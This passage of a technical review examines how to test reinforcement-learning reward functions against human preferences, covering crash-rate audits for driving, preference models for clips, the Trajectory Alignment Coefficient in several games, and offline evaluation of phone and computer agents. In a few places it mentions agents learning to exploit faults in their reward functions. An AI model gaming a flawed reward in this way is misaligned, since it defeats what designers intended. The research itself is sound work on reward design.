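The team compared these figures with police-reported collisions in the United States. As a very low bar, they estimated the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, the crowd function, gives driving a higher return than parking for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers. The comparison is rough, since police reports miss minor collisions and crowded junctions are more hazardous per kilometre than ordinary roads. But these differences would have to amount to a factor of about 2,000 to close the gap.

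The result also depends on how long the car stays parked, because both functions deduct points for time. The audit let the parked car wait until the time limit, which is 20 seconds in the simpler intersection scenarios. The 60-second limit in other scenarios from the same paper lowers the parked car's return from −1 to −3 and moves the indifference point to about one crash in three trips. If "parked" instead means the car never sets out and gets a return of 0, the crowd function ranks it above even a successful drive, which has a return of −31.4. A designer therefore has to specify what the car does instead of driving, and for how long.

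One objection is that a realistic crash penalty could stop an agent from learning to drive, because the agent crashes often early in training and may learn to stay still instead. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value during training. People would still check the final reward function, with the penalty at its true value.

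### Why single trips hide an error about risk

A ranking of single trips gives their order but not the size of the gaps between them, and the accepted crash rate depends on the gaps. In the example with returns of 10 for arriving and 0 for parking, any negative number for the crash produces the same ranking:

| Return for a crash | Crash rate at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 99 in 100 |
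| −10 | 1 in 2 |
| −50 | 1 in 6 |
| −5,000 | 1 in 501 |

All four reward functions would get a perfect score on the three single trips. We need a mixture of outcomes to tell the functions apart, as with the risky policy in the earlier example.

The mixture's crash rate has to be high enough for people to reject it but low enough for the reward function to favour it. A car that crashes on one trip in ten reveals the problem with the intersection function, which scores it −0.29 and the parked car −1. It doesn't reveal the problem with the crowd function, which scores it about −263 and the parked car −120, the same ranking people would give. If the car crashes on one trip in a hundred, the crowd function scores it about −55 and ranks it above the parked car, though most people would still prefer the parked car. With mixtures at several crash rates, all clearly unacceptable, testers don't have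 to guess the rate at which the reward function scores the two cars equally, and people don't have to name an exact acceptable risk.

Mixtures can reveal errors that have nothing to do with crashes. Suppose a reward function equals the share of the route completed. It ranks a full trip above half a trip, and half a trip above none, which looks sensible. But it also gives the same expected return to a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues say they would certainly prefer the second service for their own commutes.

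### Two ways to judge a short clip

The audit's trips run from start to finish. Designers often show people short clips instead, which are quicker to watch. But when people rank clips, they may consider what would happen after a clip ends, which the reward function's score does not include.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two models of how people choose between clips. The usual model, partial return, assumes that people go by the sum of the rewards within each clip. The probability of preferring clip 1 is

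P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum₁ − sum₂))

Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, and a larger lead makes the preference more certain. The alternative model uses regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. If every action has a certain outcome,

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

where V* is the highest return an agent can still get from a state. The probability has the same form, with regret₂ − regret₁ in place of the difference between the sums.

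A small example shows how the models can conflict. A delivery van loses 1 point per step, gains 50 for reaching its destination, and can pick up a coin worth 1 point. These rewards are exactly what the designer wants. Two clips each start five steps from the destination and last three steps.

| Clip | Sum of rewards | V* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the destination | −3 | 48 | 0 |
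| Drives away and picks up the coin | −2 | 42 | 5 |

Most people would prefer the first clip, because its van is nearly at the destination. The second clip has the higher sum, so a check based on sums records a disagreement even though the reward function is correct. Letting both vans finish removes the disagreement, because the first van's complete trip has a return of 45 and the second's has a return of 40. The second van needs eight more steps to reach the destination.

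Comparing clips can also miss a real fault. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the van +1 per step instead of −1. Both clips gain 6 points and keep their order, so the check gives the same result. Yet the best policy is now to avoid the destination and collect points forever. Comparing the complete trips reveals the mistake, because the detour has a return of 62 and the direct route only 55. Knox and colleagues prove that, in general, adding a constant to every reward does not change the sum model's preferences between clips of equal length, although it can change the best policy when trips can vary in length.

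### What people did in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants learned a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, in which reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted a dollar or two. They practised driving the van, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They could answer "same" or "can't tell" instead of choosing a clip. The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

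The researchers had taught participants the true rewards, so a faulty reward function could not explain a preference for the clip with the lower sum of rewards. They removed participants who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences better than the sum of rewards did. Reward functions learned under the regret model also tended to produce better policies.

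The researchers gave the sum model some advantages. They collected a second batch of clip pairs solely to improve its results, because using it with the first batch alone had produced policies that did worse than acting at random. They had also designed the game so that bad driving was easy to recognise but the best route was often hard to work out, which should count against a model that assumes people can recognise the best action. However, they tested only one game with simple rules, and people may judge differently when they know less about what will happen next.

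Training on the sum model often works well even though the model describes human preferences poorly, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) investigates why. Good training results are therefore not evidence that people rank clips by their sums.

### Changing how people judge

Designers could also try to get people to judge clips the way the score assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to do this in a similar delivery game. They randomly assigned participants to a group steered towards sums, a group steered towards regret, or a control group. They measured how well each preference model, given the true rewards, predicted the participants' answers.

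In the first experiment, the screen displayed each clip's sum or its regret. Displaying these values requires knowing the true reward function, so the experiment served as a proof of concept. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities before judging clips without it on screen. In the third, only the question changed. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

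| Method | People per group | Shift towards sums | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the method had no effect. The tests compared individual answers, and answers from the same person are not independent, so the smaller experiments are probably less conclusive than their p-values suggest.

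Training people to calculate regret had no effect once they moved to a new game set in space. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired people out, and participants in that group did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people in the new game already followed regret more closely than people trained on sums followed sums.

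Rewording the question is easy, but the effect is hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up, including any luck in the tunnels. The question did not significantly shift answers that way, but it did shift them significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. A designer who changes the wording should therefore test it on a task with known rewards before relying on it.

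The designer could instead change the score by adding V* at the end of each clip to the clip's summed reward. But finding V* means working out the best policy for the reward function under test, and a fixed test set should avoid that computation. Showing complete trips is usually simpler when they are short enough to watch.

### Why both trajectories need the same start

Complete trips can still produce a false disagreement if they begin in different places. Suppose one van starts two steps from the destination but wanders and takes four steps to arrive. Another starts ten steps away and drives straight there. The first van's return is 46 and the second's is 40, but a person judging the driving would probably prefer the second van, which made no mistakes. The first van scored higher because it started closer, and an agent cannot choose where it starts, so the disagreement does not point to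 a fault in the reward function.

If every action has only one possible outcome, the regret of a complete trip is V*(start) minus its return. Two vans that start in the same state have the same V*(start), so the two models rank their trips identically. The audit's three driving trips fit this pattern, since the car can crash, arrive or stay parked from the same starting position.

Shaping is another reason for the condition, because it can reverse the order of trips with different starts. In the example, a shaping term with Φ = 10 at the nearer start and 0 everywhere else lowers the wandering van's return to 36, below the other van's, without changing the best policy.

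The guarantee that Muslimani and colleagues prove for trajectories with a shared start applies only if the trajectories continue indefinitely, so it doesn't cover clips. Without discounting, shaping adds Φ(end) − Φ(start) to the sum of a clip, which can change the ranking of two clips that start in the same state but end in different ones. If Φ equals V*, the shaped sums in the coin example are 0 for driving towards the destination and −5 for driving away. The shaped reward function agrees with people about these clips and the original one does not, although both lead to the same best policy.

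Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most training of language models on human preferences treats a response as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the preference models. They expect the difference to matter more when people judge longer interactions.

When chance affects the outcome, comparing even complete trips from the same start can give misleading results. A reckless driver may arrive safely while a careful one is hit by someone else. Someone judging their decisions will prefer the careful driver, but the reward function may correctly give the reckless driver's trip the higher return. Asking people to compare the two ways of driving, with the likely outcomes of each, avoids this problem as long as both start from the same range of situations.

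## How many ranked episodes are enough in a grid world and a racing game

Knox and colleagues needed only three imagined trips because they knew which mistakes to look for. A designer without a particular mistake in mind usually records a range of agents and asks someone to rank the recordings. Watching the recordings takes time, so it helps to know how few are enough. In a small grid world, Muslimani and colleagues found that 12 episodes, each a complete run of the task, gave Trajectory Alignment Coefficient scores similar to those from 1,200. A system for designing rewards in a racing game later used the same coefficient, but probably gained little from it because it had collected too few judgments.

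### A grid world with four rewards

In the grid world, Hungry-Thirsty, an agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it must then return to the water before it can eat again. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

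A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues studied 30 experts who wrote such functions. One expert chose −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. This function works when the food and water are close together. When they are in opposite corners, the best policy is to stay by the water, hungry, and collect 0.5 on most steps, because the walk to the food is so long that the agent often gets thirsty on the way.

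Most of the experts (83%) chose their numbers by rating how good each condition was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over an episode, which is why staying by the water yields a high total reward. Of the 30 experts, 25 wrote functions that led to the right policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 wrote functions that also did so when food and water were in opposite corners.

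### Twelve episodes and 1,200

Muslimani and colleagues built their test set by pausing the agents' training at various points and recording episodes of their behaviour. They sorted the episodes by task score into a low group (1 to 29), a medium group (30 to 59) and a high group (60 and above), and drew four at random from each. The best possible policy averages about 96.

They then asked whether 12 episodes were enough. They took 54 reward functions (31 written by the experts and 23 additions and variants) and computed each one's coefficient on a small set of episodes and on a set of 1,200. They measured the rank correlation between the two lists of coefficients and averaged it over 50 small sets of each size.

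| Episodes in the small set | Average correlation with 1,200 episodes | Standard deviation | Comparisons to rank the set, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 | 22 |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 | 29 |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 | 84 |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 | 525 |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 | 3,768 |

The last column is log₂(n!), rounded up. Guaranteeing a full ranking of n episodes takes at least that many pairwise judgments.

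Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.828 means that the small and large sets rank two reward functions in opposite orders in roughly 9% of cases. Using 25 episodes reduces this to 3.5% but requires about three times as many judgments. The spread between sets also matters because a designer draws only one. A set of 12 whose correlation is one standard deviation below average orders about 14% of the pairs differently from the large set.

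All of these figures measure sampling error. The small sets and the set of 1,200 came from the same sampler, so if the sampler never produces some behaviour, both sets lack it and their scores still agree. In the maze task, a small sample of expert rollouts would have given Mirage nearly the same score as a large one, and neither would have revealed its flaw.

In the grid world, the sampler could not include an episode in which the agent stays by the water, however large the set. That agent never eats, so its task score is 0, and the low group starts at 1. Yet some of the experts' reward functions lead to this behaviour.

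All the episodes also came from a single layout, with the water in the agent's starting corner and the food in an adjacent one. Muslimani and colleagues fixed the layout because shaping can change the ranking of episodes that start in different states. But at least 11 of the 30 experts wrote functions that were right when the food and water were in adjacent corners but wrong when they were in opposite ones. A designer could use several layouts and rank each episode only against others from the same layout, since the coefficient can be computed without a judgment on every pair.

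It is also unclear which agents produced the episodes. According to the main text, the researchers partly trained them on different reward functions, but according to the appendix, all of them trained on the task score. (The appendix also lists scores for only 11 of the 12 episodes; one from the medium group seems to be missing.) The difference affects coverage because an agent that is still learning the true task fails mostly through lack of skill, while one trained on a faulty reward function may have learned to exploit the fault. If the appendix is right, the episodes in the test set varied in skill but included no reward hacking.

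Twelve episodes may still have been enough to find most faults in this task, because its reward functions are simple. The return depends only on which of the four conditions the agent is in at each step. Adding the same amount to all four rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the ranking of 200-step episodes, so a designer can effectively get only two quantities wrong. An error in either affects almost every episode. A fault confined to one spot, like Mirage's, is impossible here because the reward doesn't depend on where the agent is. A neural network that assigns its own reward to every state can have many more local errors, and the grid-world result doesn't show that 12 episodes would find them.

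### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues also tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. They showed 11 reinforcement learning practitioners the 12 ranked episodes, with video clips, and then pairs of reward functions. Each participant made four choices seeing only the reward functions, four seeing each function's coefficient as well, and four seeing the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. A choice was correct if agents trained on that function got higher task scores, both at the end of training and over training as a whole.

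Participants chose correctly 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it and 95% with the plot added. Without the coefficient, 55% of participants did no better than guessing. They also took about half as long with the coefficient, though this difference was not statistically significant and the times exclude ranking the episodes.

The choices were fairly easy for the coefficient. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function ended with an average task score below 2, against 30 to 52 for the better one. Two reward functions supplied the worse option in eight pairs. All 11 very poor functions gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, which none of the better ones did. Someone who knew to avoid that could have made 11 correct choices without any ranked episodes. The study is therefore good evidence that practitioners overlook this mistake and that the coefficient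 alerts them to it, but it provides little evidence about subtler faults.

The researchers ranked the episodes by task score, without a human expert, but told participants that the ranking came from a domain expert. They also used the task score to decide which choices were correct, so the ranking matched the measure of success perfectly. A real expert would make some mistakes and might care about things the task score leaves out.

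### When the result depends on the algorithm

How well agents perform after training depends on more than the reward function. Booth and colleagues had already trained agents on 5,196 reward functions in the same grid world and ranked the functions by the task score the agents accumulated during training. The rank correlation was 0.07 between the rankings from discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between those from learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. For 107 reward functions that the experts had written, the correlations between the rankings from four learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

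In one case, an agent received a reward of 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and a penalty of 1 in every other condition. Over 1,000 training runs, the average total was between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8.

These totals include the early part of training, so some of the disagreement reflects how quickly agents learned rather than what they finally did. Even so, the result limits what any ranking of episodes can predict. Changing the learning rate or the algorithm may turn good trained agents into useless ones, but it does not change the returns of the ranked episodes or the coefficient, so ranking more episodes would not help. Muslimani and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over several settings and three algorithms, but the algorithms (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA) are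 closely related.

In a small task, designers can distinguish a bad reward function from a failure to learn by computing the function's best policy directly. Booth and colleagues identified the experts' faulty reward functions this way. They computed the best policy for each function with a planning method called value iteration, then checked whether it scored as well as the best policy for the true task. This is impractical in a task with many states, where designers have to train an agent and hope that its policy comes close to the best one.

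### Filtering reward functions for a racing game

Training a full-strength agent in Gran Turismo 7, a racing game with realistic physics, takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses the coefficient to discard unpromising reward functions before training.

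In each iteration, a language model writes ten candidate reward functions for an agent that should win races, follow the rules and drive in a sporting way. The filter computes each candidate's coefficient on the preferences collected so far and keeps the best five. The system trains an agent on each for a fifth of the usual time. A vision-language model, which takes video as well as text, then compares the five agents in all ten pairs. A person watches the winner and writes comments, which go back to the language model for the next round. The system adds the ten new preferences to the earlier ones.

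The filter's recordings are useful test behaviour because they come from agents that had optimised earlier candidates. They include the tricks those candidates rewarded, so a new candidate that rewards the same tricks will score badly. A candidate with a new kind of fault can still pass. The system would then use a training run on the faulty candidate, and the resulting behaviour would enter the test set one iteration later.

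The filter had too few preferences. Each run started with none and lasted at most four iterations, so the filter had 0, 10, 20 and then 30. To see how many it needed, Ma and colleagues pooled the 400 preferences from ten runs and drew random subsets of different sizes. They computed each reward function's coefficient on a subset and checked how often the function with the higher coefficient in a pair had produced the preferred agent. The filter did comfortably better than guessing only when it had about 100 preferences. They concluded that the filter had probably contributed little to their results.

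Even 100 preferences may be too few. The subsets came from the same 400 preferences used for the test, so each subset was tested partly on its own preferences. The subsets also mixed agents from ten separate runs, which probably gave more variety than 100 preferences from a single run would.

A simple calculation helps show why ten are too few. Suppose each preference is an independent draw, and one candidate agrees with 80% of all possible preferences while another agrees with 70%. The first candidate is clearly better, so the filter should keep it.

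| Preferences | Chance that the better candidate gets the higher coefficient |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 100 | 94% |

With ten preferences, the two candidates tie 18% of the time and the worse one wins 22% of the time. The real filter had less information, because its ten preferences came from only five recordings and so were not independent.

The candidates were also much alike. Ma and colleagues could make nearly all of the generated functions match the best one almost perfectly by adjusting their weights, so the functions differed mainly in how they balanced the same few considerations. Separating such candidates takes more evidence than separating a working reward function from a broken one, which is what most of the grid-world choices required. The tests also differed, since small sets in the grid world had to reproduce the scores from a larger set, while the filter in the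 racing game had to predict which agent would drive better after training.

### How far the judges agreed

The preferences came from a model, GPT-4.1, so Ma and colleagues compared its choices with those of ten people who knew the game.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 78.5% |
| Model with people, video and driving data | 74.1% |
| Model with people, driving data only | 71.5% |
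| Model with people, video only | 63.0% |

With both kinds of data, the model agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with one another. It relied mostly on the driving data, while the people judged from video alone.

These rates also limit the coefficient. If there are no ties, 78.5% agreement corresponds to a coefficient of 0.57. A reward function that ranked drives exactly as one person does would therefore score about 0.57 against another person's preferences and about 0.48 against the model's. A low score in this task can mean that the reward function is wrong or that the judges disagree about what good driving is.

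The model was also shown only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever was shorter, of races that took 10 to 30 minutes. If an agent started driving badly later, the preferences would not reflect it, however many there were.

In all ten runs of the full system, the final agent stayed within the limits for collisions and time off the track. In three of them, it finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward function that experts had refined by hand. A version that generated and trained one candidate per iteration stayed within the limits in eight runs and beat GT Sophy in one. Since the filter had so little data, the full system probably did better because it trained five agents and picked the best.

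Ma and colleagues also tried to repair two poor reward functions by adjusting their weights until their rewards correlated almost perfectly with those of the best function on a set of recorded laps. Retraining with one of the adjusted functions produced a better agent. Retraining with the other produced an agent that finished in higher places but collided more often. Near-perfect agreement on recorded laps was therefore not enough to reproduce the behaviour of the agent trained on the best function.

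### Higher coefficients and better agents

In their 2026 follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani and colleagues replaced the simulated expert with a real one. One of the researchers watched the 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, the moon-landing game, and judged them without seeing any scores. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match the expert's preferences. All 11 could see the returns of both clips in a pair, and six also saw the coefficient after each change.

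Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. Of the five people without the coefficient, one produced an agent that almost always landed on the pad, and the other four produced agents that never did.

Readers can use the individual results to compare the coefficient directly with the outcome of training. The study also included the game's default reward function and 20 functions that a program had learned from the expert's preferences by two methods.

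| Reward functions | Coefficient | Share of landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Three tuned by participants | 0.24–0.42 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Four tuned by participants | 0.61–0.68 | 0, 1.00, 0.99, 0 |
| Four tuned by participants | 0.73–0.81 | 0.17, 0.60, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Default | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Ten learned with Soft-TAC | 0.81–0.88 | 0.70 on average |
| Ten learned with cross-entropy | 0.80–0.85 | 0.50 on average |

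A low coefficient reliably predicted failure here, since all three functions below 0.5 failed completely. Above that, the coefficient was a poor predictor, and functions with nearly the same coefficient produced agents that always landed on the pad and agents that never did. The default function disagreed with the expert on about one pair in five and still worked every time, while the learned functions had much higher coefficients and did worse. The learned functions had an advantage on this measure because the program had fitted them to the expert's preferences.

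This may be partly because the coefficient gives every pair the same weight. In some pairs both landers failed, and the expert preferred, for example, a quick crash to a long hover that ended in a crash. Misranking such a pair lowers the coefficient as much as ranking a crash above a landing, although the first mistake hardly matters once an agent has learned to land. The reason Booth and colleagues identified may also apply. The researchers trained every agent with the same algorithm, so some failures may have come from reward functions that were correct but hard for that algorithm to learn from.

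Soft-TAC, one of the two learning methods, turns the coefficient into something a program can maximise. For each pair it computes

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the result responds to the difference. The average over all pairs approaches the coefficient as α grows, provided there are no ties. The curve flattens at both ends, so a pair that the reward function gets badly wrong has almost no influence on further training. Cross-entropy, the standard method, keeps pushing hard on such pairs. Muslimani and colleagues present the flattening as protection against mistaken judgments, and they prove that, in the limit of large α and with a reward function that fits all the correct judgments, random errors affecting fewer than half the judgments of any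 pair leave the best solution unchanged. The cost is that a badly wrong pair may be a correct judgment that exposes a real fault, and in that case the method largely ignores it.

Soft-TAC and cross-entropy were also tested in Gran Turismo 7, where the results gave less reason to trust small differences in the coefficient. The test of fast solo driving used 1,429 preferences based on lap times. Soft-TAC reached a coefficient of 0.97 and cross-entropy 0.965, a difference of a few pairs at most. But agents trained with Soft-TAC's rewards were about seven seconds faster per lap and failed to complete a lap with 1.2 of the game's 552 cars on average, compared with 11 for cross-entropy. The two reward functions ranked the recorded laps almost identically and differed in only one weight, with one giving progress along the track about 15 times as much weight as the other.

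In the experiment on timid driving, the learned reward functions had coefficients between −0.32 and −0.24, so they contradicted more of the preferences than they matched. A designer who looked only at the coefficient would have rejected them. But agents trained on the Soft-TAC versions drove as intended, with about one collision per race compared with 4.4 under the default rewards. The program could change only the weights for overtaking and collisions, and the fixed weights for everything else probably dominated the returns of the recorded races.

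Muslimani and colleagues also tested the effect of set size by drawing random subsets of 25, 50, 75 and 100 from the 118 preferences about aggressive and timid driving. A reward function's average coefficient hardly changed with subset size, which they took as evidence that small sets are reliable. But without ties, the average over random subsets of any size should equal the coefficient on the full set, because the subsets are drawn from it. A designer needs to know how much a single subset's coefficient can differ from that average, and whether the coefficient would stay about the same on races from other drivers, including agents trained on the reward function under test.

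## Computer-use agents checked only against recorded demonstrations

The test sets for the grid world and the moon-landing game contained both good and poor behaviour. Developers of agents that operate phones and computers often have only examples of good behaviour, recorded from people completing tasks. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when such recordings are used for both the training reward and the test.

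Their agents are vision-language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the model receives an instruction, a list of earlier actions and a screenshot, and outputs an action such as clicking, typing text or ending the task. The models first learned to imitate about 81,000 recorded steps. During reinforcement learning, the model then proposed eight actions for each recorded screen, and a program compared them with the recorded action. The program never carried out the proposed actions, which reduced the resources needed for training.

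### A reward that credits one valid action

In its simplest form the reward is

r(s, a) = 1 if a = ã(s), and 0 otherwise

where ã(s) is the recorded action in state s. Let A*(s) be the set of valid actions, meaning all those that correctly advance the task. Yang and colleagues call the reward partially verifiable if r(s, a) = 1 implies that a is in A*(s), while r(s, a) = 0 does not imply that a is outside it. A match shows that the action is valid, but a mismatch may be either a mistake or another good way to proceed.

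The training reward, a tenth of which is for correct formatting, is a little more tolerant. A click may land anywhere inside a box around the recorded target, and typed text only has to share enough words with the recorded text. This allows small differences in how the agent performs the recorded action, but a different valid action still counts as a mismatch.

*LiteGUI* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file manager with three ways to create a folder. We can suppose that the person in the recording clicked the toolbar icon, and add one obvious mistake for comparison.

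| Action | Reward | Person's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Click the toolbar icon (recorded) | 1 | Valid |
| Open the context menu | 0 | Valid |
| Press the keyboard shortcut | 0 | Valid |
| Close the window | 0 | Mistake |

A test set containing only the recorded action reveals no fault, because the reward function gives full marks to an action that the person also approves. Adding the mistake, closing the window, doesn't help, since the reward function and the person both rank the icon above it. The fault appears once the test set includes the other two valid actions, which an agent might well choose. The reward function ranks the icon above these two equally good alternatives and scores them no higher than closing the window. It now differs from the person on four of the six pairs, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient falls from 1 to 0.33.

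On a single screen, each of these differences involves two actions that either the reward function or a person rates equally, while the other does not. Over a whole task, the differences can add up until the reward function ranks two attempts in the opposite order from a person. Suppose a task has five steps, and every valid alternative leads to the same next screen as the recorded action. An agent that follows the recording for four steps and then closes the window without saving gets a return of 4. An agent that completes the task but uses a keyboard shortcut on two steps gets 3, though a person would prefer this attempt. The recording has a return of 5, so a test set of recordings never includes this pair.

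Even a match with a recorded demonstration is reliable only if the demonstration is correct. Yang and colleagues report errors in about 20% of AndroidControl, a set of phone recordings that researchers often use as a test. They used a model to filter a sample of 500 steps, which left 398.

### How much the recordings leave out

*MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) counted the valid actions on 4,173 screens from 508 recorded phone tasks. Language models suggested actions for each screen, people added to the suggestions and removed bad ones, and three annotators voted on the result. Screens had 2.95 valid actions on average, so a recording with one action per screen omits about two thirds of them.

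They then scored the same agent on about a hundred tasks in several ways.

| Method | Success, all tasks | Success, tasks with the most crowded screens |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the one recorded action | 16.2% | 29.2% |
| Match with any annotated valid action | 34.0% | 47.9% |
| People judging the agent's complete runs | 32.3% | 17.4% |

Crediting the alternatives brings the overall score close to the human one. Im and colleagues describe this as 94.72% agreement with people, but the figure compares overall success rates, not results on individual tasks, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, the offline test greatly overrated the agent.

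Im and colleagues attribute this to the test always taking the next screen from the recording, whatever valid action the agent chooses. The recording usually follows the shortest route, so an agent that picks a longer one is back on the short one at the next step. It never has to deal with the screens its own choice would have led to, or recover from a wrong turn.

Omitted actions can also harm training. Wu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a 2-billion-parameter model that completed 11.56% of the desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. Rewarding one recorded action reduced success to 6.56%, while rewarding any annotated valid action gave 11.84%. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place for a single click, did not reflect the drop and stayed between 42.3% and 42.7% throughout.

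### Two conditions for predicting success

Yang and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two problems. Let M be the offline score, which is the probability that the agent picks the recorded action, averaged over the recorded screens. Let η be the average probability that it picks a valid action that is not in the recording. If a task lasts at most H steps, the probability J that the agent completes it satisfies

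J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

The expression in brackets is the probability of an invalid action on a recorded screen. C adjusts for the difference between those screens and the ones the agent reaches. It is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of the probability that the agent is in a state at that step to that state's share of the data. Multiplying by C therefore bounds the chance of an invalid action at any one step, and summing this bound over the H steps bounds the chance of at least one invalid action in the run. The proof assumes that a run can fail only if it contains an invalid action.

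C plays the same role as the coverage factor K in the maze task, so the theorem again requires the data to include every state the agent can reach.

For M to predict success, C has to stay bounded, and η has to be small or about the same for every agent in the comparison. Yang and colleagues illustrate the condition on η with a single decision, where C is 1:

| | Recorded action | Other valid action | Invalid action | Offline score | Success |
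|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Agent B has twice the offline score of agent A but a much lower chance of success. A tester who has only the recordings cannot calculate η, and so cannot tell that the offline ranking is wrong.

The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee in most tasks. Suppose a task passes through ten different screens that are equally common in the data. An agent that follows the recording is certain to be on the third screen at the third step, but that screen makes up only a tenth of the data, so C is 10 even for a perfect imitator. If the agent has a 1% chance of an invalid action on each screen, its chance of finishing without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, but the bound guarantees only 1 − 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.

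### Offline and online scores during training

Keeping the agent close to the recorded behaviour can limit both C and η. Yang and colleagues penalised the agent for moving its action probabilities away from those of the starting model, which had learned by imitation, and based the penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They prove that a strict enough limit on this divergence bounds both C and η, provided the starting model mostly picks recorded actions. The penalty makes the agent less likely to leave the behaviour that the test set covers, but it doesn't widen the test set.

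They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models with and without the penalty and tested versions saved during training. The offline score was accuracy on the cleaned AndroidControl steps. The online score was success on 115 tasks in AndroidWorld, where agents operate emulated phones and a program checks the final state of the device.

The training reward rose about equally in both conditions, but without the penalty both scores got worse during training. The correlation between offline and online scores was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. The theory predicts this, but the evidence is weak. The reported p-values imply about 14 saved versions per condition, and a standard test for a difference between two correlations then gives p = 0.11. Pooling two model sizes may also have raised both correlations, because a larger model can do better on both tests.

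The results for the 3-billion-parameter model show how far the two scores can diverge:

| Training | Offline accuracy | Online success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Imitation with more weight on actions | 44.5% | 13.0% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning without the penalty | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with a small penalty | 55.8% | 25.2% |
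| The same, then reinforcement learning with a large penalty | 49.8% | 20.0% |

On the 398 offline steps, the model trained by ordinary imitation is about five steps ahead of the other imitation-only model. Online, it completed 6 tasks and the other model completed 15.

Reinforcement learning with the one-action reward nearly doubled success here, but a similar reward almost halved it in *LiteGUI*. Both reward functions give the maximum score to their own demonstrations, so checking them on those demonstrations could not have shown which one would improve success.

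Yang and colleagues also tried penalising mismatches less when few of the eight proposed actions matched the recording, since a mismatch is then more likely to be a valid alternative. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised AndroidWorld success from 39.1% to 42.6%, a gain of four tasks.

For comparison, they trained models to click on a described button, a task with one step and one correct target. Scores on two benchmarks of this skill correlated at about 0.98, even without the penalty. This supports the view that multiple steps and multiple valid actions cause the problem, although both benchmarks are offline.

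### Why many reward functions fit the same demonstrations

An older form of this problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations to infer the reward function that the demonstrator was presumably maximising. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper by Ng and Russell, characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and treats the large size of this set as a key difficulty.

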